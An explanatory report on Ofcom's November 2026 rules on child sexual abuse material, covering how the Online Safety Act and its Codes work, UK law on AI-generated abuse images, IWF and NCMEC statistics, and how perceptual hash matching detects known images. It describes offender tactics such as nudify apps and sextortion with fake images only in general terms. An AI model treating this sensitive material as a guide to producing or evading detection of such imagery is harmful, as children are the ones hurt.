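# Ofcom's November 2026 rules on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images

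## What Ofcom announced in November 2026 and how the law works

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, videos and other material that show or facilitate the sexual abuse of children. It is illegal in the United Kingdom whether it was photographed or made on a computer. This includes AI-generated CSAM, which is material made or altered with a generative AI model, including altered pictures of real children. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published decisions on what online services should do to find CSAM, remove it and shut out the people who share it. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect their users and makes Ofcom responsible for enforcing those duties.

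The decisions take the form of changes to Ofcom's Codes of Practice, the statutory documents in which it recommends measures a service can take to meet its duties. Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, laid the drafts before Parliament the same day. They amend four existing Codes and add a fifth, as Murray explained in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026). Two of the existing Codes deal with illegal content and two with the protection of children. Each pair has one Code for search services and one for user-to-user services, which are sites and apps where people can encounter what other users generate, upload or share. The new Code has "Proactive Technologies (unknown content)" in its title, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), which lists the drafts.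 Proactive technology is software that looks for illegal content without waiting for a user to report it.

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) sets out these main measures:

- More services should use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known illegal images. The measure now expressly covers pornography sites that carry users' uploads.
- Certain services should use proactive technology that can detect abuse images nobody has yet identified. LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* named all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms among them.
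- Providers should ban users who generate, upload or share content in the Act's wider category of child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), which includes grooming as well as CSAM.
- Providers should act to keep illegal content out of the feeds that their systems recommend to children.
- Providers that do not want to apply the existing protections against grooming to every account should use highly effective age assurance, meaning age checks that meet Ofcom's standard, to work out which accounts need them.
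- Providers should use hash matching to detect terrorism content.
- Providers should apply sanctions to UK users who share or upload illegal content.

No measure on this list is specific to AI, but Ofcom cited AI as a reason for acting. It said that advances in the technology had worsened the scale of the problem, according to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*. Ofcom expects the measures to take effect from early 2027.

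### Decided, but not yet in force

Some of the press described the measures as a plan. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*, for instance, refers to what services will have to do "under the proposed rules". "Proposed" is accurate in that the measures had no legal effect on the day of the announcement and will have none until Ofcom issues the amended Codes. More importantly, though, the word wrongly suggests that people could still contest the measures with Ofcom, when the time for doing so had passed more than a year earlier.

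Ofcom must consult before amending a Code, unless the changes are minor. Section 41 of the Act requires it to consult representatives of providers, of UK users and of children; people who have suffered the harms in question; experts in human rights and law enforcement; and several office-holders, including the Information Commissioner and the Children's Commissioner. For this package, Ofcom opened consultations in April and June 2025. The June consultation, much the larger of the two, ran from 30 June to 20 October 2025. Ofcom's November 2026 statement responds to the views it received.

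The November package leaves out several measures that Ofcom had proposed. Ofcom fast-tracked two of them separately earlier in 2026, hash matching for intimate images shared without consent and protocols for responding to a crisis. It dropped others, including restrictions on how users can interact with children who livestream. It dropped those restrictions because the government plans to ban under-16s from social media, which means many services will soon have to check ages anyway. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reported criticism of that choice, on the ground that Ofcom should use every tool it has. Ofcom had also proposed in 2025 that services use automated tools against grooming, fraud and illegal suicide content. The November measure on unidentified content covers only images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom will consult on a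 broader range of harms in spring 2027, but has not yet published that proposal.

On 24 November Ofcom proposed new Code measures under which services would have to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report. It invited responses until 20 January 2027, and these may change the text, including the 48-hour limit, whereas the drafts of 16 November can no longer be changed in this way.

Section 43 of the Act governs the remaining stage, which is parliamentary. Ofcom submits its draft to the Secretary of State, who can either direct Ofcom to modify it or lay it before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. For a Code about CSEA, the grounds for directing a modification are limited to national security, public safety and, exceptionally, public health or relations with another country. The minister laid the November drafts on the same day Ofcom submitted them, so the government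 chose not to direct any changes.

Either House then has 40 days to resolve not to approve a draft. If one does, Ofcom may not issue the Code in that form and must prepare another. Otherwise, Ofcom must issue the Code exactly as laid, and it comes into force at the end of a 21-day period that begins on the day of issue. Parliament can reject a draft under this procedure but cannot amend it. News reports that the duties are "subject to parliamentary approval" suggest that Parliament must vote for a draft, but the law does not require this.

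The start date is vague because of how the 40 days are counted. The count begins on the day of laying and excludes any period in which both Houses adjourn for more than four days. Without a break, the period that began with the November laying would end on 25 December, but Parliament's Christmas recess will extend it by the length of the recess. If both Houses were away for 18 days, for example, the period would end on 12 January 2027. If Ofcom issued the Codes the next day, they would be in force from the start of 3 February. Early February is therefore about the earliest the measures could take effect, but they could start later because the Act sets no deadline for Ofcom to issue a Code once the 40 days are over.

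Ofcom's measure on intimate images earlier in the year suggests some caution about dates. When Ofcom brought that measure forward, it expected it to take effect "as soon as this Summer". Ofcom's decision came on 18 May, in its *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse, and the amendments were in effect by 30 September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026). That took about four and a half months, and the same interval from 16 November would end in late March. The new measures should move faster because Parliament's Christmas recess is much shorter than its summer one, but "early 2027" may well mean March.

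### From the Act's duties to a Code

The changes on that day are easier to understand if we follow the law from its beginning, using the example of a file-sharing site that is run from abroad and used by many people in Britain.

The company must first establish whether the Act applies to it. Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared. This includes file-sharing sites, social networks, messaging apps, forums, dating apps and many games. The Act can apply even if the company is based abroad, provided its service has the necessary link with the UK. A service has that link if it has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market, and it can also have one if its content poses a material risk of significant harm to people in the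 UK. The Act also covers search engines. A website that publishes only its own pornography, with no uploads from users, falls under a separate part of the Act on age checks, which is why Ofcom specifies "user-to-user" pornographic services when it recommends hash matching.

Section 9 requires a provider in scope to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of how likely users are to encounter illegal content on the service, how likely people are to use the service to commit or facilitate certain offences, and how much harm could follow. The assessment must consider CSEA separately from other kinds of illegal content and take account of who uses the service, what its functions allow and how its algorithms spread material. The provider must keep the assessment up to date and revisit it before making any significant change to the service. When Ofcom (2024) published its first Codes on illegal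 content on 16 December 2024, it gave providers three months to complete the assessment.

Section 10 contains the main duty. The company must take proportionate measures, in the design or operation of its service, to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, including CSAM, and to manage the risks found in its assessment. It must also run systems designed to minimise how long such content stays up and to take illegal content down swiftly once the company knows of it. What counts as proportionate depends mainly on the findings of the risk assessment and the provider's size and capacity, so a hobbyist's forum and a company with a billion users may fulfil the same duty in different ways. These duties have been in force since 17 March 2025, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Online Safety Act in force*.

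The duty to take "proportionate measures" does not specify what those measures are, so the Codes describe concrete steps that Ofcom recommends for complying with each duty. Section 41 requires Ofcom to produce the Codes, including one on CSEA. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026), the June draft that introduced the crisis protocols, shows how an entry is structured. The entry first identifies the services to which the measure applies, in this case those likely to be accessed by children that are either at high risk of certain kinds of harmful content, or both large and at medium risk. It then gives definitions, the recommendation itself ("The provider should prepare and apply…"), and a list of safeguards for users' privacy and freedom of expression.

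Where a measure depends on a level of risk, the provider's own assessment helps determine whether the measure applies to it. A company that rates its risk too low can therefore appear to be exempt from a recommendation that Ofcom wrote for companies like it. Ofcom can challenge the assessment, because making an adequate one is a duty in itself, but it has to look into the matter first.

Under section 49(1), in Part 3 of the Act, a provider that takes the measures the Codes recommend for a duty "is to be treated as complying" with that duty. This gives the Codes an unusual legal standing and providers a generous safe harbour. If the file-sharing company adopts every recommended measure relevant to its service, Ofcom cannot treat abuse images that still get through as a breach of the corresponding duty. A company that adopts only the cheap measures does not get this protection.

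The safe harbour explains why Ofcom needed new measures even though companies have had a duty to act against CSAM since March 2025. A provider that follows the existing Codes has already done what the law requires. If Ofcom is dissatisfied with the results, it has to add measures to the Codes, because tougher enforcement cannot get more from that provider.

### "Should" in the Codes, "must" in the headlines

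Under section 49(5), a provider may also try to comply "by acting otherwise" than a Code recommends, if it pays particular regard to users' privacy and freedom of expression. It must keep a written record of which recommended measures it did not take, what it did instead and how this amounts to compliance. When Ofcom assesses the alternative, it must consider whether the provider's measures extend across all relevant areas of the service and contain suitable safeguards. Under section 50, failing to follow a Code does not by itself make a provider liable to legal proceedings.

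Little of this came across on 16 November. Ofcom's formal statement uses "recommending" and "should" throughout, but its news release that morning was titled *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The government went further. The headline of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) refers to "new laws" that "force porn sites" to use technology, and attributes them to Ofcom, which has no power to make laws. A few lines down, the same press release switches to "should", saying that services "should boot off predators". Even the minister's careful written statement contains one slip. Murray told Parliament that providers are "already required" to stop strangers from contacting children, but in Ofcom's account of the same measure, the Codes say that they should.

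Saying that companies "must" take the recommended measures is therefore wrong as a description of the law, though it is a fairly good prediction of what will happen to a company that does nothing. The duty in section 10 is binding, and a company that can't show it has taken a recommended measure or done something comparable will struggle to argue that it has complied. Ofcom has to take the Code into account when it decides, and so does any court considering the question. The penalty is for breaching the duty, and for a large company it can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

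The alternative route gives providers more choice for some measures than for others. A provider can avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. It has less choice with hash matching, which is used to recognise copies of images already confirmed as illegal. It is hard to think of a method that does this equally well without comparing files to a list of such images.

Ofcom's actions after its measure on intimate images took effect also suggest that providers planning for 2027 would be unwise to rely on the difference between a recommendation and a duty. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer accurately describes it, Ofcom expected platforms to have hash matching in place by 30 September or show that they curb the spread of such images by other equally effective means. By 25 November, Ofcom was describing this recommendation as a duty, referring to providers' "duties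 to have automated technology" of this kind. It had opened two investigations into companies it suspected of falling short and was writing to more than 1,000 services about their obligations.

The new rules raise the standard by which Ofcom will judge whether a company has met its existing legal duties. Strictly, they add no new duties, although Oliver Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's online safety group, said in remarks from the announcement carried by LBC that they "impose important additional legal duties on companies".

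### Why AI-generated images need no rule of their own

Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* relies on the criminal law to define illegal content, rather than listing prohibited images. Content is illegal if using, possessing, viewing, accessing, publishing or disseminating it is a "relevant offence", meaning a crime of the kind that the Act covers. Whether a service has to act against an AI-generated image therefore depends on whether any of these acts would be such a crime, and the criminal law settled most of that question long before generative AI existed.

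The central offence is in section 1 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, which applies in England and Wales. It is a crime to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. Scotland and Northern Ireland have parallel offences. The Act now defines a pseudo-photograph as an image that appears to be a photograph, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". Parliament added those words through Part VII of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, when the worry was people editing pictures on home computers, but they also cover images made by AI generators.

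A second provision from the same year covers AI-generated pictures that may not show a real person. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives the impression that the person shown is a child. This applies even if some of the person's physical characteristics are those of an adult, as long as the predominant impression is of a child. The prosecution does not have to find a victim or prove an age. Reeds Solicitors' *AI-Generated Indecent Images and UK Criminal Law* concludes that AI-generated or altered images can easily fall under the 1978 Act if they are realistic enough.

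That offence covers only images that look like photographs. Drawings, cartoons and computer-made pictures that don't look like photographs can instead be "prohibited images of children" under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The test for a prohibited image is narrower. The image must be pornographic, it must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must either focus on a child's genitals or anal region or depict one of a list of sexual acts. Possessing a prohibited image carries up to three years in prison, against up to ten for making or distributing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph. The distinction matters less for a platform than for a defendant, because the Online Safety Act counts both offences as CSEA.

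Human and automated moderators therefore do not need to establish an image's origin. Under the Act, providers must treat content as illegal when they have reasonable grounds to infer that it is, based on the information reasonably available to them. For a realistic image, the relevant facts are that it looks like a photograph, that the person in it looks like a child and that it is indecent, all of which are visible in the image itself. If the law required proof that a camera was involved, the origin of every convincing AI-generated image would be open to dispute, and moderators would have little means of resolving it.

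The *Online Safety Act 2023* is similarly neutral in defining user-generated content, which includes what a user makes or posts with the help of software or an automated tool. But its duties about illegal content cover only regulated user-generated content, on a service where other people may come across it. If a chatbot produces an abuse image for one person who cannot share it with other users there, the image is still criminal, but in early 2026 the company behind the chatbot generally had no duty under the Act to prevent it. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* reported that Ofcom had clarified this, and that the government had announced on 16 February that it would legislate to close the gap.

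## The growth of AI-generated abuse images since 2023

The best-known figures on AI-generated CSAM come from two charities that count different things. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs a hotline that finds CSAM, assesses it against UK law and works to get it taken down. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from online companies and the public. The IWF's totals include only images that an analyst has assessed, whereas a CyberTipline report records a suspicion and may concern a chat or an account rather than an image.

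The IWF's analysts check what the public sends in and also search for material themselves (IWF, *A guide to our report*). In the IWF's statistics, a "report" is a web page on which an analyst has confirmed illegal content, and one page can hold thousands of images. Ofcom uses this data in its policy work under an agreement the two bodies signed in November 2025 (IWF, 2026).

### The IWF's count, year by year

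The IWF began monitoring AI imagery in early 2023 and says its analysts confirmed criminal AI-generated content in 51 reports that year. The images were realistic in 42 of those reports, and the other nine contained prohibited images such as cartoons.

That small total depended heavily on where the analysts looked. In a separate study in September 2023, they examined 11,108 AI-generated images shared on a single dark web forum within a month. The IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) reported that 2,978 of them broke UK law and that 2,562 of those could pass as photographs. The IWF rightly keeps the study out of its annual figures because it would swamp them.

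In 2024 the hotline confirmed 245 reports, 193 of them with realistic material. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists 7,063 realistic items in those reports, almost all still images. In 2025 there were 491 reports with realistic material, containing 8,029 images and videos, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The table shows these counts alongside NCMEC's reports, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

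| Period | Web pages with realistic AI-generated CSAM (IWF) | Still images (IWF) | Videos (IWF) | Reports with a link to AI (NCMEC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | – | – | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,050 | 13 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 | over 400,000, without Amazon's |
| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – | – |

The IWF's data for 2025 show very different changes depending on what is counted. Web pages rose by 154% and videos rose about 260-fold, the figure that Fortune (2026) and many others led with. Still images fell by about a third. Images and videos together rose by only 14%, a figure the IWF also published, in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The most likely explanation is that people who make this material moved from still images to video as better video tools became freely available. The IWF's analysts have the same impression,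 though the IWF says it does not record such shifts.

The reported growth also depends on which months are compared. In July 2025 the IWF (2025) announced a 400% rise in web pages, from 42 in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025, but the count for early 2024 was low. Subtracting these counts from the annual totals leaves 151 pages for the second half of 2024 and 281 for the second half of 2025, a rise of 86%.

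In October 2026 the IWF (2026) reported that it had found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in six months, more than in the whole of 2025. The figure covers only still images, as Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) points out, so it does not show whether videos kept growing. The 2025 total was also low compared with 2024, when there were about 7,050 still images. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be around 12,600, nearly three times the 2025 total but only about 80% above 2024.

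### Where the 8,400% rise comes from

On the day Ofcom published its decisions, the Childlight Global Child Safety Institute, a research centre at the University of Edinburgh and UNSW Sydney, launched its 2026 index of child sexual exploitation. Childlight said reports linking generative AI to such exploitation had risen by more than 8,400% in two years, from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) included the institute's caution that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed to the rise, and that not every report involves an AI-generated image.

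The reports are NCMEC's, and Childlight was right to be cautious about them. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 total as follows:

- More than 200,000 reports indicated some link to AI but did not contain enough information to show what the link was.
- More than 145,000 concerned users who applied AI tools to existing CSAM files without a text prompt.
- More than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate CSAM.
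- More than 12,000 came from companies that had found CSAM in the data used to train AI models.
- More than 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM.
- More than 3,000 concerned other uses, such as exploitation through chat.

In half of the reports, it is unclear how AI was involved. Less than 2% concern people making or holding AI-generated CSAM, the category that best fits the usual headline. Adding the attempts and the altered files brings the share to about 45%, but an IBTimes UK article on Ofcom's rules described all 400,000 reports as "involving AI-generated abuse material".

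NCMEC received over 1.5 million AI-linked reports in 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services and contained "no actionable information", according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Childlight's figure leaves these out, so they do not explain its rise from 4,700 to 400,000. They probably do explain much of what the press reported in 2025. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* (2025) gave NCMEC's count for the first half of that year as 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier. That half-year count is apparently higher than the full-year total without Amazon's reports, so it almost certainly included many of them. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025) gave a higher figure, 485,000, and described them all as reports of AI-generated CSAM.

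Better reporting must account for some of the remaining rise. NCMEC's report form had no option to mark files as AI-generated until October 2023, so for most of the baseline year companies had no standard way to flag them. Companies have rarely used the option since. Between January 2023 and December 2025 they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. The amount of AI-generated material recorded in American data therefore depends a good deal on how much NCMEC's staff have time to label.

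A change in offenders' behaviour alone also seems unlikely to explain how fast reports rose. There were 6,835 reports in the first half of 2024 and 67,000 in the full year, so about 60,000 arrived in the second half, nearly nine times as many as in the first. New tools might cause such a jump, but so might a few large companies starting to report.

Changes in the law can have a similar effect. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes that increase directly to the REPORT Act, a US law that widened what companies must report. It does not link the Act to the rise in AI-related reports, and the Act probably had less effect on them. Still, NCMEC's explanation for the twelvefold rise in trafficking reports is a good reason not to treat the 85-fold rise in AI-related reports as an 85-fold rise in abuse. The annual totals are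 not enough to work out how much of that rise is due to each cause.

### AI's share of all abuse material

AI-generated material made up a small share of what the IWF recorded in 2025, despite rapid growth from a base of 13 videos and 42 web pages. The IWF identified 4,586 of the 449,298 criminal images it recorded that year, or 1%, as AI-generated, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The share was higher for videos, at 3,443 out of 63,682, or 5.4%, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. Web pages with realistic AI-generated material accounted for only about one in 635 of the 312,030 reports that the IWF confirmed that year, a total given in The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026).

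The AI-generated share of images and videos combined rose from about 1% in 2024 to 1.6% in 2025, partly because the total fell. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2024* gives a total of 729,696 criminal images and videos for 2024. The 2025 total was roughly 513,000, even though the number of confirmed web pages rose.

In the American data, the 400,000 AI-linked reports were about 2% of the 21.3 million that NCMEC received in 2025. The share of files was smaller. NCMEC's staff have labelled 158,000 files as AI-generated since 2023, and even if all of them had arrived in 2025, they would be only about 0.25% of that year's 61.8 million files.

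These percentages are minimums, because AI-generated images are hard to recognise. In 2024 IWF analysts recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested it, and the IWF acknowledged that the true number could be higher. Analysts used to mention an overly polished look as a sign of AI, but the IWF found that by 2025 many images were grainy, badly lit and quite ordinary. When analysts mistake an AI-generated image for a photograph, they record it as one, so the statistics will probably omit more AI-generated images as the tools improve.

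The AI-generated videos also tend to be worse than other criminal videos. The IWF reports that assessors placed 65% of them in Category A, the most severe of the UK's three grades, compared with 43% of the others. AI-generated still images were more often in Category A than other still images (23% against 15%), but they were also more often in Category C, the least severe (64% against 50%).

### What the images do to real children

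The low share is less reassuring because many AI-generated images show real children. NCMEC counts more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Other offenders are classmates who use "nudify" apps to turn an ordinary picture into a fake nude, which then circulates at school.

British children report this themselves through Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the helpline Childline to get sexual images of under-18s taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports where the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed illegal images in 268 of them, up from 221, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). "Fake" is the child's own description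 and includes editing without AI. Children have only been able to choose it since 2025, which may account for some of the increase.

Other images show children whose abuse was photographed years ago. Offenders collect pictures of particular victims and can use AI to produce new ones. In 2023 Susie Hargreaves, then the IWF's chief executive, said that survivors who already knew records of their abuse might be circulating now also risked seeing themselves in abuse that had never happened. According to the IWF, many of the newer videos show worse abuse than the original recordings. Removing the old images does not stop new ones from spreading, because newly generated images match nothing in the databases that platforms check.

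Offenders can also use fake images to blackmail children who never sent a nude picture. Children have long been told not to send one, and this advice protected those who followed it. NCMEC has now seen cases in which a child refused, and the offender made an explicit fake and used it to threaten the child into sending real pictures. It is unclear how common this is. NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, a category that includes sexual blackmail, but its breakdown does not separate cases involving fake images.

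Police who find a realistic abuse image have to work out whether it shows a real child who needs rescuing. Ian Critchley, who led on child protection for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said in 2023 that AI was already affecting the officers who try to identify every real child in abuse material. The IWF feared that officers could miss children in danger while they investigated thousands of images of children who did not exist. By April 2026 researchers were telling Fortune that the volume was overwhelming investigators. None of these accounts measures how many hours forces lose, but they are plausible because even trained analysts cannot always tell AI-generated images from real ones. Mistaking a real photograph for an AI-generated one may be worse than the reverse, because the officer may then stop looking for the child in it.

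The IWF also makes the broader claim that viewing such images can increase the risk that a person goes on to physically abuse a child. This may be true, but it cannot be tested by counting images.

### A clear trend and an unknown total

The rise in AI-generated videos is the best-supported finding in these figures. The IWF warns that its video total depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. But more searching alone is unlikely to explain a 260-fold increase in videos in a year when the same analysts recorded a third fewer AI-generated still images. The videos also changed, from choppy successions of pictures in early 2024 to realistic films with several characters and sound in 2025. The Report Remove figures point the same way and do not depend on search methods, because children make those reports themselves.

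Neither charity's data can show how much AI-generated CSAM exists, because both charities record only what somebody has found or reported. They don't count an image that stays on its maker's computer. The totals also don't show how many children are affected. The IWF notes that some creators produce large sets of images of the same child. A single fake nude that circulates at a school, on the other hand, may never reach a hotline.

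Reports can also fall while abuse continues. In the Philippines the reporting rate dropped by 62% between 2023 and 2025, yet livestreamed abuse remains a problem there, according to Childlight's index. Surveys measure prevalence better because they reach children who never reported abuse, but only 22 of the 103 countries and areas that Childlight examined had representative survey data on both offline and online abuse.

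Ofcom also cannot tell from the IWF's worldwide totals how much of the AI-generated material appears on services that people in Britain use, or which services those are.

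## Hash matching for known images, from the first Codes to their extension

After an analyst confirms an abuse image, copies can circulate for years because people save it and upload it elsewhere. Hash matching is a way to detect those copies. Ofcom recommended it in the first Codes on illegal content, and in November 2026 widened the range of services that should use it.

### What the first Codes recommended

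Ofcom generally left companies a lot of freedom over moderation. It told providers to run a moderation system and, where relevant, listed factors to consider when designing it. According to Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), it had considered specifying in detail how to set up these systems, or setting detailed targets for what they should achieve, but it lacked the evidence to be that specific and saw no consensus on the best approach. Automated detection was one of the few areas where Ofcom was more prescriptive, and the measures there dealt mainly with CSAM.

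Whether a user-to-user service should use hash matching depended on its size and on how the provider had rated the risk of CSAM images in its own assessment. The measure covered three groups of services on which people can share photographs, videos or other images:

- services with more than 7 million monthly UK users, if the risk was medium or high;
- services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, if the risk was high;
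- file-storage and file-sharing services of any size, if the risk was high.

The third group is included because a size threshold alone would have exempted some of the worst sites. A small file host may have few regular visitors and still store images that thousands of people reach through links posted elsewhere. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* describes smaller file-hosting and file-storage services as at particularly high risk of being used to distribute CSAM.

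The criteria left out some services with a medium or high risk. A pornography site or forum with 500,000 UK users fell outside the measure even if it assessed its own risk as high, as did a social network with 5 million users and a medium risk. Like every user-to-user service, these services still had to review content they suspected was illegal and take it down swiftly once they knew it was, but the Codes did not recommend that they search for known images.

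The second measure was for services to check the links their users post against lists, kept by organisations such as the IWF, of web addresses where analysts have found CSAM. Ofcom recommended this with the same thresholds of 7 million and 700,000 users, but the relevant risk was that users would post links to CSAM, and there was no special rule for file-sharing services. Ofcom also recommended that search engines keep listed addresses out of their results. Checking links is technically simple, but the lists need constant updating because the material moves to new addresses.

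Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2024) went to Parliament on 16 December 2024, and the measures took effect with the safety duties on 17 March 2025. Ofcom started an enforcement programme on file-storage and file-sharing services at once. In *IWF welcomes Ofcom duties, but warns more needed*, the IWF's interim chief executive, Ray-Hill (2024), approved of the scanning for known images but called for more ambition. Ofcom already planned to go further, and said in December 2024 that it would consult on more automated tools in spring 2025.

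### Two kinds of fingerprint

A hash is a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, so a company can check whether it holds a listed image by comparing hashes, without needing a reference copy of the image. A slight change to the file affects some kinds of hash more than others.

A cryptographic hash changes completely with any edit. If one pixel of a photograph becomes slightly darker, about half the bits of its hash change, and comparing the two hashes won't reveal that the pictures are nearly identical. This makes false matches so unlikely that a company can ignore them, but it also makes the method easy to defeat by accident. Many apps shrink and compress pictures on upload, so a photograph that has passed through two or three services usually has a different cryptographic hash from the original, although it looks the same.

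A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like. In a simple version, a program shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and calculates their average brightness. It then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Resizing or compressing the picture hardly affects which parts are light and which are dark, so most of the digits stay the same. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, is a more refined system of this kind. The Codes recommend perceptual hash matching for CSAM. Ofcom later recommended hash matching for adults' intimate images, and described the technology as catching "the same or similar versions" of a picture.

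To decide whether two hashes are similar, the program usually counts the positions at which they differ and declares a match if the number is no higher than a set threshold. The example below uses invented hashes of 16 binary digits, or bits. The first belongs to a listed image, and the program compares the other three with it.

| Picture | Hash | Differing bits | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 5 |
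|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | – | – | – |
| Compressed copy | 1011 0011 1110 0001 | 2 | Match | Match |
| Poorer copy, resized and compressed many times | 1001 0011 1100 0110 | 5 | No match (missed) | Match |
| Unrelated holiday photograph | 1010 0110 0110 0100 | 4 | No match | Match (false) |

With a threshold of 2, the program finds the first copy, misses the poorer second copy and does not flag the innocent holiday photograph. A threshold of 5 catches both copies but also flags the holiday photograph. No threshold gets all three right, because the holiday photograph is closer to the listed image than the poorer copy is. A threshold of 4 would be the worst choice, since it flags the holiday photograph and still misses the poorer copy.

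The risk of false matches grows quickly as more differing bits are allowed. There are 65,536 possible strings of 16 bits, and 137 of them lie within two bits of the listed hash, so an unrelated picture with a random hash would match about once in 480 tries. Within five bits there are 6,885 strings, and the chance rises to more than one in ten.

Real systems use much longer hashes, which makes matches by pure chance extremely rare. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released in 2019, has 256 bits, and two pictures usually count as a match if their hashes differ in no more than about 30 of them. But many photographs share a layout, such as a pale figure in the middle of a dark room, and a program that records little more than light and dark can give two such pictures similar hashes. False matches therefore come mostly from pictures that resemble each other in the features the hash records,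 and a company has to measure how often they occur among its own users' uploads.

Even a very low error rate can produce a high share of wrong flags on a service with little CSAM. Suppose users upload 10 million pictures a day and the software wrongly flags one innocent picture in a million. That makes ten false matches a day. If users also upload 90 copies of listed images that the software catches, one flag in ten is wrong. If they upload only one, ten of the eleven flags are wrong, although the software is just as accurate. This matters for the extension because some of the services it adds will be ordinary sites where known images are rare.

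Ofcom did not set a number for the threshold, but asked providers to strike an appropriate balance between catching listed images and avoiding false matches. Leaving the number open is sensible because hashing systems count differences in different ways, but it means two companies can both follow the Code and catch different shares of the same images.

### From an analyst's screen to a blocked upload

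An analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) first confirms that an image is criminal and grades its severity. The IWF then calculates the image's hash and adds it to a list that it supplies to companies. The list had 2,883,015 hashes in April 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation, 2025) and has since passed 3.2 million.

Police seizures are the other large source. British forces put the images they find on suspects' devices into the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), a national system that also helps officers identify victims and saves them from grading the same picture again in every case. The IWF has access to CAID, and its analysts have assessed and graded more than two million images from it. Police find material that may never have appeared on a public web page, so an image from a suspect's hard drive can be on the list before anyone tries to upload it to a social network.

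The analyst's decision matters more than any later step. If an analyst lists a lawful picture by mistake, every service that uses the list will block exact copies of it, whatever its matching threshold. Under the Codes, providers should therefore take hashes only from sources that have expertise in identifying CSAM and arrangements for correcting errors and keeping the list secure.

When a user uploads a picture to a service that uses the list, the software calculates the picture's hash and looks for a close enough entry. It can do the same for video, using frames taken at intervals. Ofcom recommended that providers check new uploads before other users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards, and check content already on the service within a reasonable time. A file host that scanned only new uploads would leave years of stored material unchecked.

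If there is a match, the provider can remove the picture or stop it from appearing at all. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport presents it as an advantage that this can happen "without anyone having to see it first". This benefits both the people in the pictures and the moderators, who would otherwise look at abuse all day. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* adds that hash matching spares companies from reviewing every upload by hand.

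In the first Codes, Ofcom said human moderators should review an appropriate proportion of what the software detects, because false matches would go unnoticed if nobody checked. A company might, for example, automatically remove a picture whose hash is identical to a listed one and send matches close to the threshold to a moderator. The Act also requires providers to deal with complaints from users whose content they take down as illegal. This safeguard is weaker here than elsewhere, since people may hesitate to argue with a company that has just accused them of sharing child abuse images.

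### Why new AI-generated images get through

Hash matching can detect a newly generated image only after an analyst has found it, assessed it and added it to a database. The same is true of a new photograph of real abuse. Generative AI makes this weakness more serious because one person can quickly produce many new images, and an analyst still has to find and assess each one.

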